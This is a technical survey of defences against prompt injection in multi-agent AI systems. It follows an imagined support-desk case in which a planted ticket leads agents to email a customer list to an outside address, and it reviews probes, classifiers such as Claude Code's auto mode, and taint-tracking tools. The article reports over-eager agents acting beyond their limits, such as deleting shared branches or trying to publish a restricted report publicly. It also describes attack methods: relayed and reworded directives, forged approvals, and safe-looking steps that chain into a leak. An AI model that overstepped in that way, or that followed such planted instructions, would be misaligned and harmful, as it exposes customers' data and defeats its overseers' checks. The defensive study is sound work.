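Probes that Zhu and colleagues trained to distinguish hijacked runs from normal ones did much better. At a false positive rate of 5%, they caught between 86% and 100% of hijacked runs across the nine models. Timing made a large difference. For one model, a probe caught 97% of hijacked runs when it read the activations as the tool's text came in, but only 53% when it read them as the agent wrote its next call.

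These were single agents, and the probes were trained and tested on the same banking scenarios. A high score on such a test calls for some caution, because a probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the injection.

### Replies in a fixed format

A *schema* specifies which fields a reply may contain and what each may hold. Ordinary software can check a reply against it before the orchestrator reads anything. At the support desk, the ticket agent's reply might have these fields:

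- order number: digits only, and the same number as in the ticket;
- reason for the delay: one of five codes;
- refund due: a date, or empty;
- summary: free text.

In step 5, the software would reject a "required follow-up" because the schema has no field for it, but it could not reject the same sentence inside the summary. A schema check on a free-text field confirms only that the field contains text, so one such field can carry an instruction or a customer list.

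Because the employee asked for a summary, a better design than removing it may be to show it directly to the employee and give the orchestrator only the three other fields. The orchestrator then never reads anything the attacker could have worded. This works as long as no other agent needs the summary, for example to write a reply to the customer. If one does, the software can at least limit the field's length and refuse addresses and links in it, but a short instruction in plain words could still get through.

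A hijacked ticket agent can still choose a false value, such as the wrong delay code or a refund date when no refund is due. The company could then pay a refund it doesn't owe, but the false value would not leak the customer list.

Some evidence suggests that checks of form do little by themselves. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) tested checks on message formats, routes between agents and each agent's permitted capabilities. Across six benchmarks, these reduced the success rate of attacks only from 27.1% to 26.4%. In one example, a task about one student's quiz grew into a request for every student's records. The checks let the request through because it had an acceptable form and went by a permitted route. However, the format check looked at a message's declared type, which is a much looser restriction than a list of five codes, so the result is weak evidence about schemas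 without free text.

### When agents reword the directive

Rewording got past the most resistant orchestrator in OMNI-LEAK, and it can also defeat a detector that relies on the attacker's phrasing. In the support-desk trace, the orchestrator receives a "required follow-up" in polite business language. Some detectors handle such language poorly, as Munirathinam's second set of documents shows.

It is best to run the detector at step 3, on the attacker's own text. The harness should attach the ticket's score to everything the ticket agent writes afterwards, so that a polite reply based on a suspicious ticket still has that score when it reaches the orchestrator. If the attacker's text was also polite, the score would be low at both steps.

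Searching the text for an address where data would be sent is a useful second check because it does not depend on how the injected instruction is worded. However, there was no outside address to find in the ServiceNow attack, because the agents copied the restricted text into the attacker's own ticket.

### When harmless text contains instructions

Manuals consist largely of instructions, and many customers write tickets asking for something to be sent to them. A request to email a copy of an invoice looks much like a request to email the customer list.

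*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) measured how often probes confuse injections with harmless text. The study used six open models in AgentDojo and compared each attack with three kinds of harmless text at the same point in the same task. A *clean twin* was the same tool result without the injection. A *look-alike* had the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. A *harmless instruction* asked a human reader to do something, such as bring a laptop to a workshop.

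They found that the usual test of probes, which takes its harmless examples from other points in the same conversations, was too easy. A simple formula that used only the text's length and its position in the conversation, and nothing from the model, separated attacks from harmless moments almost as well as the probes did.

The remedy was to add clean runs, look-alikes and plainly worded attacks to the training data. The figures below are medians across the six models. The first three rows use the default threshold, and the last uses a stricter one, set to flag 1% of normal tool results in the training applications.

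| | Familiar applications, usual training | Familiar applications, added examples | New applications, usual training | New applications, added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Successful attacks caught | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |

Most of the improvement from 79% to 95% came from fitting the probe differently, while the added examples accounted for most of the fall in false alarms. In new applications, however, the improved probe caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the ordinary probe.

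If a judge spends one second on each flag, and 1% of tool results carry an attack, checking the flags from a million tool results would take about 88 hours with the ordinary probe and 21 hours with the better one. The same training data also helped a simple classifier that read only the text, so a company without access to a model's activations can use the method. A support desk can take harmless examples from its own closed tickets, especially ones where customers asked for something to be sent.

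Labelling the source of a text may also help a detector. Sheltron, one of the classifiers in Liu's test, accepts such a label. When Liu labelled τ-bench's harmless results as tool output instead of "other", Sheltron's false alarm rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%.

### When the filter never sees internal messages

Many companies put their filter where users' requests come in. At the support desk, it would check only the employee's harmless request for a summary. Moving the filter to the tool results covers step 3 but misses the reply in step 5 and the delegation in step 6, so the harness has to check those messages as well.

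Running the same classifier in more places is not enough. The boundary filter in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, which combined a schema check, a classifier and a length limit, did not reduce injection through messages between agents. Kachuee and colleagues provide the closest test of a named product. They ran LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source guard, with agents that used GPT-5.6 Terra. LlamaFirewall combines a prompt-injection classifier with checks on an agent's behaviour and code.

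| Benchmark | No guard | LlamaFirewall | MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena (instructions that spread between agents) | 24.0% | 22.7% | 11.0% |
| AgentLeak (private data leaking from several agents) | 23.1% | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| TAMAS (hostile and colluding agents, among other attacks) | 7.6% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Agent Security Bench (one agent) | 44.6% | 19.6% | 13.2% |

LlamaFirewall more than halved successful attacks on a single agent, but its effect in the first two rows is within the margin of error. These success rates are for whole attacks, so they do not show how many planted messages LlamaFirewall flagged.

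In MAS-Guard, the developer writes a short charter for each agent, which sets out its role and what its messages may and may not contain. A separate language model compares each message with the charter. The ticket agent's charter might allow the status of one complaint and prohibit customer lists and requests to send anything. This comparison provided most of the protection against attacks that spread between agents. With only MAS-Guard's checks inside each agent, the ACIArena rate was 23.8%, and adding the charter comparison reduced it to 12.0%.

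Kachuee and colleagues tested their own system, using charters that a model wrote with sample tasks from each benchmark. A company would have to write charters for its own agents, and a vague one would let a lot through. The researchers also rebuilt the OMNI-LEAK test with newer models. GPT-5.6 Terra and Muse Glimmer leaked almost nothing even without a guard. Grok 4.3 had an average exposure score of 16.3%, on a scale where 100% means complete theft every time, and MAS-Guard reduced this to 0.1%.

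A charter can't settle every case. If the mail agent's job includes sending customer lists to approved partners, whether a particular message is legitimate depends on what the user wanted. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested this with 8,400 emails, some of which claimed an authority the user had never given. The two versions of an email differed in a single clause. Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the original Prompt Guard scored 0.43. The follow-up item in step 5 would read the same whether or not the employee had asked for the list to go to X, so a detector also needs to see the employee's request.

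## Checking each delegation and action against the user's request

The employee in the support-desk trace asked only for a summary of ticket 4821. A detector given that request can check whether it authorises each action an agent proposes, without having to recognise the ticket as an attack. Emailing the customer list to address X fails this check whether the idea came from a planted directive, a polite follow-up item or the agent's misreading of its task.

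The test works well when agents relay instructions, because the employee's request stays the same even if agents reword a directive at every hop. It is also stricter than asking whether an action is relevant. A full refund may be relevant to a complaint about a late parcel, but an employee who asks for a summary of the complaint hasn't authorised a refund.

### Steps 4, 6 and 7

| Step | Proposed action | What the request supports | Result |
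|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The ticket agent reads the whole customer list | Reading the ticket, and perhaps one customer's record | Too broad |
| 6 | The orchestrator tells the mail agent to send the list to X | No email of any kind | Refuse |
| 7 | The mail agent sends the list to X | No email of any kind | Refuse, if the check has the employee's own words |

Step 4 is the hardest to judge because looking up the one customer who complained would be reasonable. The check therefore needs the call's input values and, preferably, the number of records.

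Step 6 is much easier to check because the employee mentioned neither an email nor address X, and nothing has left the company yet. At step 7, the email matches the only task the mail agent has seen, so a check works only if the software looks up the employee's original request, which it can find using the chain identifier in the log.

### What the classifier in auto mode reads

The best-documented system of this kind is auto mode for Claude Code, which Anthropic described in March 2026. Without it, Claude Code asks the user before running commands or changing files, but users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that people had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a second model, the *classifier*, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Auto mode is a tool for programmers, so a support desk would have to build its own version, but the design carries over fairly well.

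Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly against over-eager agents, which understand the task but go further than the user wanted. One agent, asked to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a code base), tried to delete branches on the shared server. Anthropic also considered prompt injection as a cause, but the classifier doesn't need to distinguish the two because the remedy in either case is to block the action.

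The March version of the classifier saw only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own prose because the agent could otherwise use it to persuade the classifier, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a step earlier. It removed tool results because hostile text enters through them. Suppose a file tells the agent to post the project's credentials to a web address for validation. The classifier doesn't see the file and doesn't need to, since the user never asked for credentials to go to an outside address. At the support desk, the same design would hide both the ticket and the ticket agent's reply in step 5, so the word "required" could not influence the decision.

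Anthropic also tried other inputs. When the classifier was given the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on a test of over-eager actions, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to read. When it was given only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier's instructions direct it to judge what an action would do in practice. If an agent writes a script and runs it, for example, the classifier evaluates the contents of the script. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository in use, but users can list the domains and services that belong to them. A support desk would list its own mail domain, and address X would fall outside it.

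### Two stages, and what skips them

Most actions never reach the classifier, because Claude Code automatically approves read-only tools and edits inside the project. For the rest, the model first gives a one-token answer, block or allow, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If the answer is "allow", the action goes ahead. If it is "block", the model gets the same input with a different final instruction and reasons step by step before deciding. Because only the final instruction changes, the system can reuse nearly all the computation from the first pass.

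The automatic approval of reads is a problem for step 4. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, file reads and searches skip the classifier, and Claude Code also omits them from the record it sends the classifier. If the customer list were a file in the project folder, the ticket agent could read all of it without any check. According to the March article, calls to external tools do go to the classifier, so a records database connected as an external tool would be better protected. An administrator can also list the database as a sensitive location, which makes the classifier block access to it by default in any call it reviews.

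This is a reasonable choice for programmers, whose agents read hundreds of files an hour. A support desk's agents make fewer reads, and each may contain a stranger's personal details, so the desk should probably review large reads of private data even if it lets everything else through.

### Before and after a delegation

An agent in Claude Code starts a sub-agent through a tool call, so the classifier can review the delegation like any other action. Anthropic checks at this point because the sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instruction in place of the user's message. A classifier that watched only the mail agent would therefore approve its email. The orchestrator's record still contains the employee's request for a summary, so the classifier can compare the delegation with that request.

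The outbound check can't catch the ticket agent because the delegation is harmless and the agent goes wrong only afterward. When a sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its full history of actions before the orchestrator gets the reply, since the reply alone could look innocent. If the ticket agent had saved the customer list in a shared folder, its reply might contain an accurate summary and a file name, and only the history would show where the file came from. A support desk that copies this design should make sure the history includes read actions.

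The outbound check can refuse a delegation, but the return check only adds a security warning before the reply and still passes it to the orchestrator. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but timing is probably the reason. Before a delegation, nothing has happened, and after a refusal the orchestrator only has to try again. Once a sub-agent returns, it has finished acting, so discarding its reply wouldn't undo its actions and could waste an hour of good work.

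The weakness is that the warning goes to the agent the attacker needs to persuade, and that agent may ignore it. The timing is good, though, because in tests by Mao and colleagues, corrections helped far more before an orchestrator's first action than after it. If the orchestrator ignores the warning and writes the delegation in step 6 anyway, the outbound check can still refuse it.

Anthropic now describes a third check, in which the classifier reviews each of the sub-agent's actions as it works, under the same rules it applies to the orchestrator's actions. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier checks the text of its final reply as well as its actions. If the classifier is unavailable, the orchestrator receives the reply with a note to verify the work before acting on it.

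The outbound check seems to have been flawed at first. Anthropic announced in its *v2.1.178* release notes of 15 June 2026 that the classifier now evaluates sub-agents before they launch, "closing a gap" that had let a sub-agent request a blocked action without review. The March article had already described a check at delegation, so that check either missed some cases or sometimes came too late. A company that relies on such a check should test it with a harmless forbidden task after every update.

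### Published error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first column below gives the false positive rate, and the other two give the miss rate.

| | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff: harmless calls blocked | 52 real over-eager actions: missed | 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts: missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

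The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also approves some attacks that the first stage had stopped. With both stages, 57 of the 1,000 exfiltration attempts got through, compared with 18 with the first stage alone. For programmers this is a good trade. A company might prefer the first stage alone for a mail agent that sends 20 external messages a day, since its 8.5% false positive rate would mean fewer than two needless blocks a day.

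The set contains only 52 over-eager actions because each one required a real agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session. The classifier missed nine of them, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

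None of these figures measures relays separately. The synthetic attempts included web requests carrying sensitive data, code pushed to untrusted destinations and credentials hidden in web addresses. In these attempts the tool call itself is dangerous, whereas the delegation in step 6 is a sentence of ordinary business prose. Anthropic published no separate error rates for the outbound and return checks, so the 5.7% can't be applied to either.

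Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions from ordinary use in May and June that the company's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as the deletion of production data, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users chose the mode themselves, so the gap may partly reflect who uses which mode. However, a controlled study of human approvers also favoured the classifier.

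### Approval that arrives second-hand

An agent can relay claims of permission as well as instructions, for example by telling another agent that the user has already agreed. Since March, Anthropic has made several changes aimed at this problem. According to Context Studios' *Claude Code 2.1.166*, a vendor's blog post that quotes the official changelog, messages from other Claude sessions no longer carry the user's authority. The receiving agent refuses permission requests relayed in these messages, and auto mode blocks them.

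*What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), a commentary on 58 releases between 21 May and 19 July, reports that the same rule applies to scheduled tasks, automatic notifications from other software, and messages from a parent agent to its sub-agent. These can give an agent work, but they can't approve a pending action.

That last change matters most for relays. If the orchestrator's instruction doesn't count as human approval, the classifier monitoring the mail agent has no approval for the email in step 7. But the classifier still doesn't have the employee's request, so it can't distinguish theft from an export the employee asked for. It would have to block both or rely on other rules.

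Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) describes a new Claude Code feature that lets Claude send messages between a user's separate sessions on its own initiative. A session that has read a poisoned file could therefore contact one that hasn't, much as the ticket agent in the ServiceNow case recruited another agent. The messages contain only text that Claude writes, without files or conversation history, and the classifier reviews each one before delivery. However, Anthropic allows messages between agents working together in the same multi-agent session by default, so the classifier would block a planted request there only if it looked suspicious enough to override that default.

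The classifier now blocks messages to other people that contain sensitive details, unless the user's own message authorised those details for that recipient. It also checks whether a code repository is public before the agent sends anything there. Anthropic gives an example from its own offices, where an employee had authorised Claude to share a report only within the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

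These changes now affect many more people because auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. When it wants to do something outside those limits, a separate reviewing agent decides in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how often this happens with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven.

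Auto-review differs from auto mode mainly in what the reviewer reads. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It can also look things up, but rarely does. At the support desk, the reviewer could see that address X came from a customer's ticket, whereas Anthropic's classifier could not. But the attacker's text in the ticket would then reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

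In tests on synthetic cases, the Codex reviewer caught 90.3% of over-eager actions and 99.3% of injections that aimed to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. It caught 90.2% of injections of all types, including destructive deletions. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the additional misses to cases that weren't serious enough to block. The test sets differ from Anthropic's, so the Codex reviewer's 9.7% miss rate on over-eager actions doesn't show that it is better than Anthropic's reviewer, which missed 17% of real cases. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the Codex reviewer into approving commands without the user's consent. The article does not attribute these failures to the tool outputs, so it is not evidence that Anthropic's choice is safer.

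Codex would also check the support-desk trace in fewer places. Its reviewer sees only actions that need approval, and OpenAI's listed triggers do not include delegations. The reviewer would check step 7 if the company had set its mail tool to require approval, but it would skip step 4 if the ticket agent already had permission to read the records.

The company behind the code editor Cursor launched a feature, also called Auto-review, in June 2026. Cursor's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes the test as whether the user's request justifies the action, with more leniency when the stakes are low. The reviewer is a small model that can open files in the workspace before it decides, because a command that runs a script doesn't show what the script does. The same ability would help with step 7 if the mail agent attached the customer list under a dull file name, because the reviewer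 could open the attachment and find several thousand customers in it. The tool call alone would show only the file name.

### Vague requests and genuine ones

If the employee had written "deal with ticket 4821", a planted follow-up item could pass for part of that task. The vaguer the request, the more instructions an attacker can pass off as part of it.

Anthropic reads requests narrowly. A user who wants to clear a block must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" (overwrite the history on a shared server) leaves the block in place because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers only one action. Under these rules, "deal with ticket 4821" might cover a reply to the customer, but it wouldn't cover sending the customer list to anyone. Reading requests narrowly causes more interruptions, and the misses among the 52 over-eager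 actions suggest that a model doesn't always do it even when told to. A support desk can avoid some of the vagueness by having employees choose from fixed requests, such as "summarise" or "reply to the customer", each with its own permitted actions.

Reading the request narrowly doesn't help if the employee pastes the ticket into it. The planted directive then sits among the user's own words, which the classifier checks for consent. A separate field for pasted material would let the software treat it as untrusted.

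Some users, however, do want data forwarded. A marketing manager may ask the same system to send the customer list to a mailing agency, and the delegation to the mail agent would look almost identical to step 6. Checking against the request works better here than checking text, because the manager named the list and the agency in the request and the support employee did not.

The products differ on how much such a message should permit. Codex's reviewer can approve a risky action that the user has explicitly requested, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* requires a "sufficient level of user authorization" for high-risk actions. Anthropic has moved data exfiltration into a category that the classifier should never approve. A user who wants to send the data anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The rule will annoy the marketing manager, but an attacker gains nothing by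 forging the manager's consent. The company can reduce the annoyance by adding the agency's domain to its trusted list, but it shouldn't add a public mail service, where anyone can open an account.

### Acceptable steps that add up to a leak

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes how Elad Meged, an engineer at the security company Novee, tested coding agents on the public repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the Anthropic case, the software approved a command because it looked safe, then by default published the output where an outsider could read it. These two decisions together leaked secrets, though Meged argues that neither was wrong by itself.

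Anthropic fixed each route that Meged reported and paid him for the findings, but he kept finding others. He stresses that the fixes were competent. He thinks the problem is that the software makes a safety decision early, such as "this command only reads", and later stages rely on it without checking whether it still holds. Novee sells automated security testing, so it benefits from the conclusion that vendors' checks are insufficient. The article is about automated workflows on GitHub and doesn't mention auto mode.

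The same mistake can happen at the support desk if the employee asks for a summary and a reply to the customer. Every step then has some support in the request, but the reply can still contain other customers' details.

Meged proposes checking again when one stage uses another's output. Reading a customer record was fine when the result was going to the employee, but when the result goes into an email to an outsider, the software has to check whether the employee wanted this content to reach this person. Anthropic's rule about sensitive details comes close to this because it links the content to the recipient. It can work only if the content is visible in the call, as it would be in the body of an email.

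In principle, a classifier that receives the whole session can also detect that a bulk read came before an email. But auto mode leaves file reads out of the record, and a sub-agent's actions happen in another context, so the classifier may receive only the email. For a support desk, the harness can easily give the classifier the missing fact, such as that an agent in this chain has read 4,000 customer records, without including any text from them.

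### When the classifier can't see where an address came from

Suppose the employee asks the system to apologise to the customer who filed ticket 4821, and the mail agent prepares a message to an address the employee never typed. The address could be from the customer's account, or an attacker could have placed it in the ticket. A classifier given only the employee's request and the tool call can't distinguish the two cases. If it blocks every address the employee didn't type, the system can't send ordinary replies.

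Anthropic acknowledges the problem with the example of a computing job that the user never named. The classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation to keep injected text away from the classifier. The limitation seems tolerable for a computing job, because the user can name the job and try again. It is harder to accept for addresses, since a support desk sends mail to people whose addresses the employee has no reason to know.

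Developers can show the classifier selected facts instead of everything or nothing. Since version 2.1.236, Claude Code has let a developer's own software attach a note to a tool call's result, and the classifier reads the note as information from the application. For example, after the ticket agent looks up the customer, ordinary code could record the address on file and whether the ticket contains a different one. The classifier could then allow a message to the registered address and block one to X. The note should contain only facts that the code has established, in a fixed form. If the code copied a sentence from the ticket into the note, the classifier would treat the attacker's words as information from the application.

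## Tracing where instructions and data came from

The harness can trace an email address to a customer's account or to ticket 4821 because it handled both, whereas a classifier given only the employee's request can't. If the harness labels each piece of text or data when it arrives, and copies the label to whatever the agents make from it, it can still identify the address's source when the mail agent tries to use it.

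### Taint tracking in ordinary software

Programmers call this method *taint tracking*. A website's code might mark everything a visitor types into a form as tainted. When the code copies that text or joins it to other text, the result is tainted too. A *source* is where outside data enters the program, and a *sink* is an operation that could do harm with that data, such as running a database command. If a tainted value reaches a sink, the tracker raises an alarm. A *sanitiser* is code that removes the mark after making sure the value is safe, for example by checking that an order number contains only digits.

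The method can also protect secrets by marking private data and treating the network as the sink. It works well in ordinary programs because every copy is an explicit instruction that the tracker can follow.

Some tools do the analysis before the program runs. Munirathinam mentions TaintP2X, a 2026 tool that treats the assembly of a model's prompt as a graph and checks whether an untrusted source can reach a sensitive operation. Like an exposure map, it can show only that a route exists. Labels that travel with the data show whether a particular request took that route.

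### Two labels and an alarm rule

Agents need two labels on every value. One records whether an outsider could have written or influenced the value (*trusted* or *untrusted*), and the other whether the system must keep it from outsiders (*public* or *private*). The labels combine as follows:

- an output is untrusted if any of its inputs was untrusted;
- an output is private if any of its inputs was private.

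The harness counts everything in an agent's context as input because it can't detect which parts the model used. It raises an alarm when an untrusted source has influenced an agent's proposed call to an external sink and the call carries private data. This is close to Meta's Rule of Two, applied to each call and across the whole chain of agents.

Here are the labels for the support-desk trace:

| Step | Value | Labels | Alarm |
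|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee's request | Trusted, public | No |
| 2 | The delegation to the ticket agent | Trusted, public | No |
| 3 | The text of ticket 4821 | Untrusted, public | No |
| 4 | The customer list | Untrusted, private | No |
| 5 | The ticket agent's reply | Untrusted, private | No |
| 6 | The delegation to the mail agent | Untrusted, private | No |
| 7 | The call to the mail tool | Untrusted, private | Yes |

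The customer list in step 4 is accurate company data, but the rules label it untrusted because an agent that had read the ticket chose what to fetch. (If the ticket contains the customer's own details, it is private from step 3.) Steps 4 to 6 raise no alarm because nothing leaves the system.

The alarm comes when the mail agent proposes the email, before the harness sends it. The label connects the email to the ticket, a link that doesn't appear anywhere in the mail agent's context.

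The harness has to label files as well as messages, and look up a file's label when an agent attaches it. The rule also needs a complete list of sinks, including record updates like the one in the ServiceNow attack.

### Rewording, steering and delay

Labels are harder to carry through a language model than through an ordinary program. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) gives three reasons, each with a test case.

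The model may reword what it reads. In one example, a web page tells a research agent to rewrite a confidential patient note in an analyst's style and include it in a memo. The diagnosis and treatment reach the memo, but a search for copied sentences finds nothing.

Untrusted text may also affect a decision without appearing in the result. In another case, a planted search result makes an agent send its research findings to an outside address instead of passing them to a tool that runs code, as it normally would. The attacker supplied the choice of tool and the address, but not the findings. At the support desk, a ticket could influence which records an agent looks up without any of its wording reaching the email.

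The third difficulty is that an agent may save data in one session and use it in a later one. For example, it might save a confidential forecast on the first day and use it in a report on the fourth. If the labels exist only in the memory of the first session, the forecast comes back unlabelled. The software has to store the labels with the saved text and restore them when an agent retrieves it.

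A tracker that labels the agent's whole context, as the rules above do, avoids the problems of rewording and steering. It treats everything the model writes after reading the ticket as untrusted, so it doesn't have to work out what the model did with the ticket. The disadvantage is that it also marks a lot of unrelated text as untrusted.

### Over-labelling

Suppose the employee reads the summary of ticket 4821 and then, in the same session, asks the orchestrator to email the monthly sales report to the company's accountant. The ticket agent's reply is still in the orchestrator's context, so the new delegation is treated as untrusted. Because the report is private, the harness raises an alarm. Once the orchestrator has read one untrusted reply, any attempt to send private data in that session sets off the alarm. This is called *over-labelling* or label creep.

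Starting a new session for each request would prevent that false alarm, but not the ones caused by ordinary replies to customers. Such a reply depends on a ticket, which is untrusted, and usually on the customer's record, which is private. A desk that sends 60 replies a day would get 1,200 alarms in a month of 20 working days. If one of those replies stole data, the other 1,199 alarms would be false, and employees would soon approve flagged replies without checking them.

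*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that limits the spread of labels. FIDES tracks both kinds of label and checks tool calls against policies. When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the planning model's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, so the planner's context stays trusted.

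At the support desk, the orchestrator could store the ticket agent's summary in a variable and display it to the employee without reading it. The sales report would then go out without triggering an alarm. This fails when the next step depends on what the ticket says, such as whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement, because the orchestrator has to read something from the ticket, even if only a fixed code.

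FIDES also needs someone to label the data. Costa and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, which has no labels. They could infer reasonable confidentiality labels from the task definitions but had to make assumptions about which data to trust. A company would have to do the same labeling for every data source.

### What over-labelling does to an alarm

Cai and colleagues measured the false alarms that come from labelling paths. They built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, content from an untrusted source reached a sink or influenced its use. In the other half it did neither, though many of these runs still contained both a source and a sink. They gave FIDES the same list of sources and sinks as their own system.

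FIDES flagged 108 of the 200 scenarios with a real flow and 106 of the 200 without one, so its alarms would barely help a defender tell harmful runs from harmless ones.

This test doesn't settle how well FIDES works, because Cai and colleagues chose difficult harmless scenarios and scored FIDES as a detector, although its main purpose is to control what an agent does while it runs. Their version of FIDES also raised no alarm on four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like a problem with the set-up than a weakness of labels. On the other 16, it flagged about two-thirds of both groups, which shows that raising an alarm for any path from source to sink did little to separate them.

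One remedy is to copy labels only from inputs that probably influenced the output. This reduces false alarms, but the tracker must then estimate which inputs the model used, and a wrong estimate can omit a label that the output should carry.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) keeps the labels and specifies when a call may go ahead despite them. Its default policy has labels for sensitive reads, access to credentials, text that tries to override an agent's instructions, and four kinds of risky action, including sending data outside. The labels travel with messages between agents and with retrieved text. A flagged call can proceed only if the task needs it and its target is authorised. A model's explanation can serve as evidence but can't clear a label.

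At the support desk, this would allow a reply to the customer's registered address and stop the customer list from going to X. Ordinary code could check the recipient. Deciding whether the task needs the email is harder and again depends on what the user asked for.

### NeuroTaint

Cai and colleagues tried to reduce the false alarms by looking for evidence that the source really affected the call. Their system, NeuroTaint, audits the log after the agents have finished:

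1. It builds a graph that connects sources, tool calls, saved notes and sinks, and it restores the labels of saved text across sessions.
2. For each call to a sink, it compares the call with every source that could have reached it. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for overlapping text, then for similar meaning, both in the whole source and in short passages of it.
3. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained something neutral.

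The last step would replace the text of ticket 4821 with a harmless notice. The orchestrator would then have had no reason to order the email, so the ticket must have influenced that decision.

On TaintBench, NeuroTaint caught 187 of the 200 real flows and wrongly flagged 16 of the 200 harmless scenarios. It found all 45 flows that left overlapping text, 75 of 85 that required matching by meaning, and 37 of 40 in which the source only influenced a decision. Most false alarms came from outputs on the same topic as the source, or from facts the model could have known anyway.

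A second model can then review the flagged runs. Claude Opus 4.6 removed all 16 false alarms but also dismissed eight of the 187 real flows. GPT-4.1 mini also removed all the false alarms but dismissed 61 real flows. A company could use a strong reviewer at modest cost, since it would read only the runs NeuroTaint had flagged.

These results come from a benchmark that Cai and colleagues built around the flows their system was meant to find. On two existing benchmarks, which label unsafe actions rather than flows, NeuroTaint and FIDES scored almost the same. The main test used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6 instead, NeuroTaint caught only 54.7% of the flows. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to attacks the stronger model stopped before they reached a sink, but the score doesn't separate those from attacks NeuroTaint missed.

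The audit adds about a quarter of a second per run. Because it happens after the run, it could report the theft at the support desk but not prevent it.

### AgentTracer

An investigator who already knows about the email to X needs to find the ticket that caused it. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a suspicious action and goes back through the log to the last user request before it. A language model then reads the agent's recorded reasoning to work out which earlier result led to each tool call.

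AgentTracer also expands the user's request into a list of permitted steps. If the request is to send a report, the list may include finding and reading the file, but not sending it to a different recipient. The system compares each call's action, target and conditions with this list. Starting from the suspicious action, it traces mismatched calls back to their origin. It reports an injection only if that origin is outside content, not an agent's own mistake.

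Yao and colleagues hid logs of successful attacks among 1,800 normal requests and 9,000 background tool calls from five months of use. On 600 attacks, AgentTracer identified the exact log line where the planted text entered in about 94% of cases. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, seven other methods traced the same incidents. These are some of the results:

| Method | Attacks detected | Entry point found |
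|---|---|---|
| AgentTracer | 98% | 94% |
| AgentArmor | 99% | 76% |
| Codex, reading the raw log | 93% | 70% |
| NeuroTaint | 98% | 40% |

Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of the rival systems from published descriptions, so the reported gaps may be overstated. Still, NeuroTaint's row shows that a method can detect an attack but leave the investigator looking in the wrong place.

In 100 logs without attacks, AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate links between steps (3.5%) as departures from the user's request. Yao and colleagues had first excluded 25 links where the agent really had gone beyond the request. Those departures were unrelated to injection, but an alarm based on this check alone would have flagged them too.

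### Agent-Sentry

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) checks the sources of a tool call's input values before the call runs. It adds fields to each call in which the agent must state where every value came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. It removes these fields before passing the call to the tool.

A small classifier compares the call's sources and position in the sequence of calls with earlier runs. If the result is unclear, ordinary code checks sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, against a list from earlier harmless runs. A language-model judge receives only the calls that are still undecided, along with the user's request and a short excerpt from the untrusted source.

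Knowing where data came from can settle cases that a list of approved addresses can't. In one Agent-Sentry example, some users ask the agent to email a real colleague, and a planted instruction tries to get an email sent to the same address. A list must allow both emails or block both. Agent-Sentry detects that in the attack the address came from a tool result, and the judge then finds that the user never asked for an email.

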